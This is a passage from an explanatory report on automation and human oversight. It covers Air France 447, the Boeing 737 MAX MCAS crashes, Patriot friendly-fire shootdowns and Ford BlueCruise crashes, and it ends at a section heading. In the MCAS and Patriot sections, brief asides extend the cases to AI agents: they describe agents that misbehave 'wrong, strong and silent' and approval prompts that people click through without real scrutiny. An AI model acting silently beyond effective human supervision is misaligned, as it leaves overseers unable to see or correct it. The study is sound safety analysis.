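Air France's procedure for unreliable airspeed was to switch off the automatic systems and set a known nose angle and thrust, which together keep the aircraft at a safe speed without a speed reading. Both copilots had practised this in a simulator, but not at high altitude and without the stream of fault messages they met over the Atlantic. They also had no training in manual flying at high altitude. The trouble therefore came from gaps in their training as well as from skill decay.

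The pilots had trained for stalls at about 10,000 feet, in exercises where they expected the warning. The procedure for a stall warning just after take-off called for full thrust and a nose-up angle of 12.5 degrees. The BEA suggests that the flying pilot may have used those figures. At 37,000 feet the engines could not provide enough thrust for this to work, and only a descent would have restored the speed.

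The flight director may have made matters worse. Its guidance bars disappeared when the speeds became invalid but came back automatically when two speeds agreed, whereas a pilot has to switch the autopilot on again. The bars returned in a mode meant to maintain a climb, first at 6,000 feet a minute and later at 1,400. During the long stall warning, following them meant keeping the nose up. The BEA thinks the pilot probably tried to follow them, but investigators could not tell from the recorder data whether he did. The unreliable airspeed procedure includes switching off the flight directors, but neither pilot called for that procedure.

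Cooperation between the pilots also broke down. The captain had implied that the less experienced copilot, who was flying, was his deputy, but he had not said so in front of both copilots. After the autopilot disconnected, the other copilot, who was monitoring, in effect took the lead. He noticed the climb and told the flying pilot several times to descend. The BEA judged these instructions imprecise but sufficient for the moment. He then returned to the fault messages and to calling the captain. He could not easily see the flying pilot's sidestick inputs, and the flying pilot never said what he was trying to do. The monitoring pilot also switched the right-hand display to another source of speed data just as the original source was about to recover, which prolonged the false reading.

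The two copilots had no training in working as a pair without a captain. Air France later changed its rules so that the captain names the relief pilot, who sits on the left and monitors. It also gave crews extra simulator sessions on high-altitude flight in alternate law.

### Pilot error, or design and training?

The case for pilot error starts with how little the crew needed to do. The BEA's simulation indicated that without the flying pilot's inputs, the aircraft would have rolled gradually but its pitch and altitude would have changed only slightly. The actual aircraft's engines and controls worked normally. Five of the six events that the BEA lists as leading to the accident are things the crew did or failed to do. The BEA also studied 13 earlier losses of airspeed readings on A330s and the related A340, and the aircraft stayed within its safe limits in every one.

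The same 13 flights are the best argument for blaming design and training. The BEA found no sign that any of those crews had applied the unreliable airspeed procedure. They stayed safe by holding a normal cruise attitude or descending. In a wider set of 17 similar events, many crews thought the stall warning was inconsistent with their situation. Airbus, Air France and the regulators had treated the procedure as a safeguard, and because the earlier flights ended safely, nobody examined why pilots were not using it. The BEA largely concluded that a different crew would also have been surprised at first, not used the procedure and disregarded the first stall warnings.

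The BEA found the pilot's first nose-up input fairly easy to understand, but it could offer only possible explanations for why the pilot kept pulling. Even a violent reaction did not have to end in a crash. On a TAM A330 in 2003, both pilots also pulled up when the autopilot disconnected, but they pushed the nose down when the stall warning sounded, and their altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

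Pilot error therefore explains much of how this flight differed from the others. Design and training, which manufacturers and airlines can change, explain why so little prevented that error from causing a crash. The BEA recommended reviewing the flight director and the 60-knot rule, adding a dedicated message for faults of this kind, and training pilots to deal with surprise.

Replacing the probes was another option, and Air France modified its first aircraft on 30 May 2009, two days before the accident. According to AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026), Airbus had known of problems with this type of probe since at least 2002. The new model might not have been enough, since European regulators later limited it to one of the three positions on each aircraft.

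### The French courts

The BEA does not assign blame, so the question of guilt went to the criminal courts. Airbus and Air France stood trial for involuntary manslaughter, and prosecutors had to prove that the companies were negligent and that their negligence had caused the crash. In 2023 a Paris court acquitted them, finding that they had been careless but that nobody had shown a certain causal link to the accident. It did hold them liable under civil law, as Dagouret (2026) notes in *Vol AF447*. The prosecutors had asked the court to drop the charges, but they then appealed the acquittal, according to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*.

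On 21 May 2026 the Paris appeal court reversed the acquittal of Airbus and Air France and fined each company €225,000, the maximum. Boursorama's *Crash du Rio-Paris* sets out the court's reasoning. The judges held that a fault that contributes to an accident can establish guilt even if it is not the only cause, and that the first court had failed to place the companies' faults in the chain of events that led to the crash. Airbus knew of 20 cases of high-altitude probe icing by the day of the accident, and the court found that the company had underestimated the danger and not properly informed airlines. It found that Air France had not given its pilots relevant training for such a combination of failures, and had paid too little attention to reports from crews who had experienced similar failures.

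The court called the companies "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash, according to The Standard, whereas the BEA had included the crew's actions among the causes. Both companies announced appeals to the Cour de cassation, France's highest court, where the arguments will concern points of law rather than events in the cockpit, according to Khaleej Times' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over Atlantic crash* (2026). The appeals were apparently still pending in early December 2026.

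## The Boeing 737 MAX: a safety case built on how pilots were expected to react

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing all 346 people on board. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018 with 189 people aboard, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 with 157 aboard. On each flight, one faulty sensor caused software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down repeatedly. MCAS kept acting on false data from that one sensor, whereas the autopilot on Air France 447 disconnected when its sensors disagreed.

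Boeing had foreseen that MCAS might activate when it should not, but accepted the risk because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem quickly and correct it. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) compares that assumption with what the pilots did.

### What MCAS was for and how it worked

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, in redesigned housings. Boeing found that the new engines and housings tended to push the nose up further when the angle of attack was already high. Certification rules do not allow the controls to become lighter as an aircraft approaches a stall. Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle so much like the previous model that pilots could switch to it without simulator training. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian transport safety committee's final report on Lion Air 610, Boeing used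 MCAS both to meet the certification rules and to keep the handling similar.

Pilots normally trim the aircraft with switches on the control wheel, which tilt the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS also tilted the stabiliser, to lower the nose, when the autopilot was off, the flaps were retracted and the measured angle of attack was above a threshold.

The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side and two flight control computers. Only one computer ran MCAS on any given flight, and it read only the sensor on its own side, so a false high reading from that sensor was enough to trigger MCAS. The pilots should have seen an alert when the two sensors disagreed, but Boeing had not enabled it correctly, and it worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which the Lion Air aircraft did not have.

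Pilots could interrupt MCAS by making the usual correction with the trim switches, but this also reset it. If the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again. A pilot who corrected too little each time ended up further and further out of trim. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column interrupted any nose-down electric trim, but Boeing had to disable this feature while MCAS was operating. To stop MCAS for good, pilots had to disconnect the electric trim with two cutout switches and then trim by turning a wheel by hand.

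### How its authority grew

In the first design, each MCAS activation could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees of its 4.2-degree nose-down range. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft needed more help at low speed, and in March 2016 Boeing raised the low-speed limit to 2.5 degrees. At that limit, two uncorrected activations would be enough to move the stabiliser through its whole nose-down range, instead of seven.

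In a functional hazard assessment in 2012, Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", meaning that it might reduce control or add to the crew's workload. In these assessments, engineers rate how serious each failure would be as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The rating determines how reliable the equipment must be and how closely engineers must analyse it.

Boeing reviewed this rating after the 2016 change and kept it because it considered activation at high speed the more serious case, and the high-speed limit had hardly changed. KNKT found that the simulator tests had never let an unintended activation move the stabiliser the full 2.5 degrees. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations, but judged them no worse than a single one because they assumed pilots would trim out each movement.

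Boeing told the FAA's flight-test staff about the expanded MCAS but did not update the safety assessment for the stabiliser, so the agency's flight control specialists may not have known about the change. In the same month, March 2016, the company began proposing to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed after Boeing argued that the software worked in the background, that crews were not expected to encounter it, and that existing procedures would deal with any malfunction.

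### The assumed response

Boeing told the NTSB that it used four assumptions for flight controls on all its models. Pilots would readily recognise an unintended movement and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way. They would not need exceptional skill or strength. They would immediately trim away any extra force on the column. They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised. FAA guidance supported these assumptions.

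KNKT reports that Boeing assumed a crew would respond "immediately", meaning within three seconds. The FAA's guidance for testing failures in cruise and similar phases of flight allows at least one second for a pilot to recognise a failure and at least three more before starting to recover.

These few seconds matter because MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second. After three seconds it would have moved 0.81 degrees, and a pilot could hold the nose up with the column alone. After a little over nine seconds it would have moved the full 2.5 degrees. According to an international review covered by The Peninsula, Boeing and the FAA had only considered pilots' reactions at a slower rate of 0.20 degrees per second, or 0.6 degrees in three seconds. The reviewers found no studies to support the FAA's recognition and reaction times, but they found a NASA study in which airline pilots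 took substantially longer, even when they expected an emergency.

Boeing had some evidence that a slow response to MCAS could be dangerous. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Boeing 737 MAX Report* describes a simulator test in which a company test pilot took about ten seconds to respond and judged the result "catastrophic".

### What the pilots did

Another Lion Air crew had encountered the same fault on the same aircraft the evening before the first crash. Mechanics had just replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor, and the new one read about 21 degrees too high. The captain knew about the replacement and had help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. The crew still took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to use the cutout switches, and by then MCAS had activated 12 times. They then flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand.

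On flight 610 the next morning, the left stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started at liftoff and continued for nearly the whole flight. The crew received alerts that the left and right airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. When they retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. They extended the flaps again, which kept MCAS off for more than two minutes. They then retracted them, and the voice recording contains no discussion of doing so.

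For more than five minutes the captain countered each MCAS activation with the trim switches while the first officer worked through a checklist for unreliable airspeed. The captain then asked the first officer to take over, without explaining how much trimming the aircraft needed. According to KNKT's timeline, over the last 55 seconds MCAS trimmed the nose down for about 24 seconds in total, and the first officer trimmed it up for about ten. The aircraft dived into the sea about a minute after he took control.

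On Ethiopian 302, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after lift-off, 59 degrees higher than the right sensor's. The captain's stick shaker started, his speed display dropped from 170 to 156 knots, and his flight director moved to 10 degrees below the horizon, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. MCAS activated after the crew retracted the flaps. After the second activation, they discussed the cutout switches and used them, as instructions issued after the Lion Air crash required.

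The switches stopped MCAS but left the aircraft trimmed nose-down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column while they tried to correct the trim with the hand wheel. They could not correct it. At high speed, the force of the air on the tail can make the wheel too hard to turn. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, so someone had evidently switched the electric trim back on. Five seconds later MCAS activated again, and the aircraft went into its final dive.

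| Assumed response | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|
| The crew responds within three seconds. | The captain pulls back in under two seconds, but first trims after about ten. | The captain first trims about 12 seconds after MCAS activates. |
| The crew trims until the column needs no force. | The captain largely keeps up, but the first officer's inputs are too short. | The captain counters the second activation fully but the first only partly, so the aircraft stays out of trim. |
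| The column alone can keep the aircraft level. | The pull reaches 103 pounds, against a regulatory limit of 75, and the aircraft still descends. | The pilots have to keep pulling to stay level. |
| The crew recognises a runaway stabiliser and uses the cutout switches. | The crew never uses them. | The crew uses them, but evidently restores the power later. |

On both Lion Air flights, the pilots pulled back on the control column within two or three seconds, about as fast as Boeing had assumed. But they were reacting to the force they felt, and had not yet worked out why the nose was dropping.

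### Why the simulator tests missed the problem

In Boeing's tests, engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have moved it. The test pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and saw the nose drop. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to study how pilots responded to MCAS, regardless of what had triggered it. The engineers therefore did not simulate a faulty angle-of-attack sensor, or the stick shaker and conflicting airspeed and altitude readings that the fault would also cause. The written safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed also left them out.

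In the simulator, pilots faced one problem with one obvious cue, but on the real flights they first had to decide which problem to deal with. A stick shaker suggests that the aircraft is flying too slowly, disagreeing airspeeds lead to one checklist, and a moving stabiliser leads to another. The crew of flight 610 chose the airspeed checklist, which was a reasonable response to the alerts in front of them but did not stop MCAS. The noise of the shaker might also have drowned out the sound of the trim wheel, one of the cues Boeing was relying on. The runaway stabiliser that pilots had trained for keeps moving, whereas MCAS stopped when they trimmed and started again five seconds after they let go.

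The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots, and compared the two accidents with Air France 447 in this respect. A test that included the alerts might still have produced good results if the pilots knew what to expect, but it would at least have given them the task that airline crews faced.

### What the "major" rating allowed

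The rating determined how reliable the system had to be. Under the rules KNKT describes, a "major" failure may occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours, and a "hazardous" one only once in 10 million. KNKT estimated the sensor's failure rate from about 250 MAX aircraft flying 2,000 hours each, or 500,000 flight hours in total. Each aircraft had two sensors, so the one known failure gave a rate of one in a million sensor hours. A single sensor therefore met the "major" requirement by a factor of ten, but failed ten times too often for a "hazardous" rating.

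KNKT's estimate rests on one failure, so it is very uncertain. Boeing's longer record showed 25 stick shaker activations, mostly from angle-of-attack faults, in more than 240 million flight hours on 737s. That is about one per 10 million hours, or one per 19 million for the particular sensor MCAS was using. At those rates, a single sensor would have met the numerical limit for a "hazardous" failure but not for a "catastrophic" one, which must be rarer than one per billion hours and must not result from any single fault, however rare.

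The sensor alone was not reliable enough to meet the limit for catastrophic failures, one in a billion flight hours, so the safety case relied on pilots to recover when it failed. Suppose the sensor fails once in a million hours and one crew in ten does not recover. That would cause one crash every 10 million hours, a hundred times the allowed rate. To meet the limit, no more than one crew in 1,000 could fail to recover. Three crews met this fault in service, and two crashed. Three flights are too few to calculate a failure rate, but two crashes are hard to reconcile with a rate of one in 1,000.

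The "major" rating also meant that Boeing did not have to produce a fault tree, a diagram in which engineers work backwards from a dangerous event to the combinations of faults that could cause it. KNKT thought a more rigorous analysis would have exposed the dependence on a single sensor.

### The dispute over crews and maintenance

People other than Boeing's engineers also made mistakes before the Lion Air crash. A repair company had probably miscalibrated the replacement sensor. The engineer who fitted it said it had passed the installation test, but he did not record the values, and the photographs he offered as evidence were of another aircraft. The crew who landed safely the evening before did not mention the stick shaker or the cutout switches in the maintenance log, so neither the mechanics in Jakarta nor the next crew knew about them. On flight 610, the first officer took more than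 a minute to find the airspeed checklist, and he had also had trouble with checklists in training. KNKT lists maintenance, reporting and crew performance among nine contributing factors, which it does not rank.

Investigators disagreed more sharply about Ethiopian 302. Ethiopia's investigation bureau blamed "uncommanded" MCAS inputs (The Jakarta Post, *NTSB rebukes Ethiopia over Boeing 737 MAX report*, 2023). The NTSB accepted that MCAS had pushed the nose down, but argued the crew could have recovered by following the procedures in force (Aviation Week, *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*). France's BEA thought the crew's inadequate actions and poor coordination had played a part, particularly before MCAS first activated (Flightradar24, *Ethiopian 302 final report*). The crew had also left the engines at take-off power, and the extra speed made the trim wheel harder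 to turn.

The two agencies had asked for a fuller analysis of the crew's performance, and the BEA (2023) complained that the Ethiopian bureau published its report without directly appending the BEA's comments. The NTSB also said the report left out evidence that an object, most likely a bird, broke the sensor's vane. It called the criticism about missing MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had sent information to every MAX operator four months before the crash. But Boeing sent that information as written instructions, without formal training.

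The NTSB's criticism of the crew is compatible with its 2019 findings. When the NTSB published its recommendations, its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said they concerned the gap between assumed and actual responses and did not analyse the pilots' actions. Better flying could probably have saved flight 302. But pilots and mechanics make mistakes on every fleet, and manufacturers are supposed to design aircraft to limit the consequences. Because MCAS read only one sensor, a bad repair or a bird strike was enough to leave a crew struggling to control the aircraft.

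### Wrong, strong and silent

In *When AI agents misbehave*, Woods (2025) returns to an argument he developed with Sidney Dekker about "strong and wrong" automation. In the fuller version, such automation is also silent, and MCAS is the main example. MCAS was wrong because it acted on false information. Lowering the nose would have been correct if the aircraft had really been close to a stall. It was strong because it could repeatedly move the stabiliser far enough to overpower the column. It was silent because nothing in the cockpit showed that it was active, and the Lion Air pilots had no way of knowing it existed.

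The MCAS software followed its specification, but Dekker and Woods reject the defence that the automation did not fail, because they count the sensors, the alerts and the pilots' means of intervening as parts of the same system. In Leveson's terms, MCAS was a controller with a wrong process model, meaning that its representation of the aircraft's state was wrong.

Bad design probably explains these two crashes, and a second sensor, a standard precaution, would probably have prevented them. But false readings are only one reason software can act on a wrong assessment of its situation, and a supervisor who can see what it is doing and redirect it offers some protection against the others. Dekker and Woods cite a series of accidents to support their wider claim that this risk is growing across industries. Such examples explain the mechanism well but cannot establish how common it is. Woods extends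 the argument to AI agents, and expects the consequences of their misbehaviour to grow as people delegate more authority to them.

### Changes to MCAS and to certification

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020. Boeing made three main changes to MCAS. The system now activates only if both sensors agree, it activates only once in response to a false reading, and pilots can always override it with the control column. All three changes reduce the need for crews to diagnose a problem within seconds. Boeing also revised its manuals and training. The board that reviewed the redesign asked for the final MCAS fault trees, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), so Boeing had to supply an analysis that the original rating had not required.

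The NTSB's seven recommendations in 2019 dealt with the certification process, which regulators were still using for other aircraft. The Board asked the FAA to:

- make Boeing reassess the MAX with every alert that could accompany an unintended control movement, and change the design, procedures or training where needed
- require the same of other manufacturers, and notify foreign regulators
- develop methods for checking assumptions about pilots' responses, and write them into its rules
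- set standards for cockpit systems that show pilots which problem to deal with first, and require aircraft to have them.

A joint FAA-industry study had already reported in 2002 that manufacturers had no method for estimating how likely pilots were to make errors with a particular design. KNKT was also concerned that test pilots, who usually have exceptional skill and know the aircraft well, may not react like an average crew even though they train to imitate one.

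In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. For significant design changes, the Act also directed the FAA to require safety assessments that use realistic pilot response times.

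## Patriot air defence in 2003: operators with a veto they could hardly use

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. One was a British Tornado bomber returning to Kuwait on the night of 22 March, and the other was a US Navy F/A-18 fighter returning to its aircraft carrier on 2 April. Both times, Patriot had reported an incoming missile. The Army relied on Patriot's crews to catch the computer's mistakes, much as Boeing relied on pilots to correct MCAS within seconds. The crew who fired at the Tornado had about a minute to decide and very little information that could have shown them the computer was wrong.

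### How a battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control station for the crew. It reports to a battalion headquarters that coordinates several batteries. When the radar detects an object, the computer follows it as a "track". The computer uses the track's speed, path and other features to classify the object as, for example, an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions and so threatens the battery.

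The battery also sends an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a signal that equipment on a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used an encrypted form, Mode 4, and an unencrypted code, Mode 1. No answer could mean an enemy missile or a friendly aircraft with broken equipment.

In semi-automatic mode, the computer identifies and ranks threats but fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Operators have authority over the launch in both modes, but if they hesitate in automatic mode, the system can fire without their decision. They can also abort a missile in flight.

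*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. His early studies supported the view that the automatic mode was too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use this mode.

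Crews first used the automatic mode in combat in the 1991 Gulf War, against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles that left too little time for people to control each step. The Army emerged from the war with great confidence in the mode. By 2002, official guidance made automatic engagement the default, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

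### The Tornado

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's inquiry. The Tornado had just begun its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base and was at about 18,000 feet. The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

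The battery sent a Mode 4 query and received no answer. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit instruments did not show. Ground crew had tested the equipment before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times. The airmen could have followed procedures for returning with a broken IFF only if they had known that theirs was broken. A Mode 1 query might have identified the aircraft, but the battery did not have the codes loaded.

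The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had no data link to show them the wider air picture. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had spent little time learning to recognise false alarms. The inquiry thought that if they had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they believed a missile was about to hit them, which gave them a strong reason not to wait.

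Accounts differ on how the launch happened. According to the defence news site Breaking Defense, Patriot batteries were in automatic mode. The Ministry of Defence says the crew launched the missile, and Kahn and colleagues state that in some of the 2003 incidents a person confirmed the engagement in semi-automatic mode. Whether someone authorised the launch or did not stop it, the crew accepted the computer's classification. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that the crew followed the rules for self-defence and that US Central Command found no negligence.

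### The F/A-18

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted a person to check each target before Patriot fired again. They put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. It could still pick targets, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's findings. One battery reported an Iraqi missile, and the command centre also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front reported a missile and concluded it was a target. Each report made the operators at all three posts more confident.

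Hawley attributes the report to electromagnetic interference between radars, which produced a false ballistic missile track. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, explains that Patriot radars could create such "ghost tracks" when they were close together and following the same aircraft. If that happened here, the second battery's report did not independently confirm the track, because the two radars could have produced the error together. An IFF query would not have exposed the error either, because neither a false track nor a real missile would reply. Some operators already had reason to doubt the system. A news story in the AI Incident Database quotes a reporter embedded with a Patriot battery, who saw operators wondering whether the targets on their screens were real.

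The tactical director at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," and the first available launcher fired. According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. On Hawley's account, the cause was mode confusion, as on Asiana 214, except that the director was mistaken about equipment at another site.

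Central Command's account suggests a more deliberate decision. According to its summary, quoted in NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the command centre had to launch quickly and violated the procedures for bringing a launcher to launch status. The Post reports that the centre ordered two missiles fired. Hawley's version deserves weight because he led the Army Research Laboratory's later study of the shootdowns, but the published evidence does not establish what the director intended.

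The newest type of Patriot missile switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. In Hawley's reconstruction, the seeker searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found White's aircraft. According to White's father, White radioed that he saw the launches, and the missiles hit less than ten seconds later. The power to abort a missile in flight was therefore of very little use. An Army board still recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to use it, a recommendation Hawley considers hindsight bias.

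### How 41,000 flights made rare errors likely

The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory committee to the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success overall, but identified three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents:

- Mode 4 performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.
- Air defence systems did not reliably share and match their tracks, so a battery could be almost on its own.
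- Patriot's operating methods, displays and software suited heavy missile attacks. They were a poor match for a war in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles.

The Board estimated that the roughly 60 deployed batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were two million such observations and the system mistook an aircraft for a missile once in a million, it would make two such mistakes. If crews engaged both aircraft and the nine real missiles, two of their 11 engagements would be against friends. Hawley gives the same proportion for the actual war. The error rate is only an illustration, but the example shows why trusting Patriot could seem reasonable to a crew. They would be right nine times in 11, and ignoring the system would let real missiles through.

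Patriot also alarmed friendly pilots. Two days after the Tornado shootdown, an American F-16 pilot found that a radar had locked on to his aircraft, assumed the radar was Iraqi and fired at what turned out to be a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt.

### Hawley's claim about crews

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom and one minute of panic. The shootdowns did not surprise Hawley, who had written a paper in 1992 on the risks of automated command and control. A technical specialist on the Army's investigation later told him that he had predicted everything that happened. After the Gulf War, the Army had cut training and used less experienced crews. Its exercises rewarded crews for carrying out drills correctly but gave them little practice in judging whether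 the computer was right.

Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. A crew can act as a check only if it sometimes disagrees with the computer, and Patriot crews had neither the training nor much encouragement to do so. Hawley complains that officials treat the requirement for "positive human control" as met when someone is sitting at the console. A person clicking through an AI agent's approval prompts would also meet that standard.

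The evidence from 2003 supports him, though training was only part of the problem. The Tornado inquiry described the battery's crew as fully trained but criticised what the Army had taught them. Ding doubts that more experienced operators could have reduced the risk much, because they too would have had too little time and information to overrule the system. He puts more of the blame on Patriot's development, because the Army and Raytheon, the main contractor, left most feedback from operators until it was too late to change the basic design. Operational tests had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the problem or included it in operators' training. Hawley largely agrees about development, and is no longer sure what training would be adequate for supervising a system like this.

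### What changed, and how the Navy did it differently

After White's death, the Air Force first barred Army Patriot units, which work under its operational control, from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission, so Hawley judges that the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so the restriction was never tested.

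The Army later accepted that the system could be wrong, added oversight of firing decisions and taught crews how to question a classification. Hawley found in 2017 that training was not much longer than before, and that operators still moved to other jobs before becoming truly proficient. In tests of upgraded software, crews still had incidents like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the script.

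Kahn and colleagues compare the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis, a ship-based air defence system with very similar automatic functions. The Navy prefers people to make the decisions. Several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that IFF equipment may be faulty, but also tells crews to assume that a silent contact is an enemy if time is short.

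Human judgement has failed with Aegis too. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner while fighting Iranian vessels, killing all 290 people on board. Aegis had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending towards them. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of people under stress failing to trust accurate automation.

Ding's account makes the Vincennes crew's mistake look less like simple distrust of Aegis. The display did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare altitude readings taken at different times. An engineer with combat experience had argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for displaying this rate. Aegis may also have automatically given the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for an American aircraft landing on a distant carrier. An operator who looked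 up the old number would then have seen a descending aircraft. Comparing Aegis with Patriot shows that two services can use similar automation very differently, but a few disasters in different settings cannot establish which approach is safer.

### Would more human control have saved the aircraft?

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. An operator who insisted on waiting might well have saved the Tornado. In the F/A-18 case, commanders had already added a human step, but the order meant to give them a second look triggered the launch.

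Delay is also dangerous when the missile is real. In 2003, Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them caused damage or deaths. Near the end of the 1991 war, Patriot failed to stop a Scud that hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers, although the cause was a software timing error rather than a slow crew. Hawley accepts that a large salvo could overwhelm operators who supervise too closely. But crews can fire more selectively. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that crews in 2003 let six other Iraqi missiles go because of where they were predicted to land.

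A more recent case suggests that authority is of little use without a clear picture of the situation. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s in the Red Sea within about a minute, hitting one and forcing its crew to eject. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that Houthi forces in Yemen had earlier launched drones and anti-ship cruise missiles at the same group of ships. The Navy's investigation found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that the team in the ship's command centre could not help him regain it, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

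Several of the remedies proposed after 2003 would have protected the Tornado without slowing the response to a real missile. The RAF inquiry found that a working Mode 4 reply would have prevented the false classification, and it also favoured narrower classification criteria. The senior officer who reviewed its findings recommended an IFF check after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft. For the F/A-18, the most useful safeguard might have been a clear warning to the tactical director that any launcher brought to ready would fire at once.

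## Ford BlueCruise: drivers asked to watch a car that steers itself

On two nights in early 2024, Ford Mustang Mach-E cars that were steering themselves at more than 70 mph ran into stationary vehicles on American highways, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away. Unlike Patriot's crews in 2003, both Ford drivers could have seen the danger by watching the road. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) attributes both crashes partly to overreliance on the automation. It also explains how the drivers could look away from the road even though a camera was monitoring their eyes.

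### What the car does and what it leaves to the driver

BlueCruise is a partial driving automation system, or "Level 2" on the industry's scale from 0 to 5. It keeps the car in its lane, holds a speed the driver has set and slows down behind slower traffic. The driver must watch the road, spot hazards, notice when the automation has missed one and take over at once. Drivers who subscribe can take their hands off the wheel at up to 80 mph on highways that Ford has mapped and approved. The NTSB praised Ford for having the software enforce this operating limit.

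The car is weak at detecting stationary vehicles. Radar can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking hard for no reason endangers the traffic behind. Ford therefore designed the cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it does not slow for a stationary vehicle that the sensors have never detected moving. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, still operates at those speeds, but only when camera and radar data together indicate with high confidence that the obstacle is real. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this type to reach that level of confidence for a stationary vehicle at night and at high speed.

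So on a fast road at night, the driver was the only dependable protection against hitting a stopped car. The owner's manual warned that the car might not detect vehicles without tail lights at night, but it did not mention the 65 mph cut-off.

### San Antonio and Philadelphia

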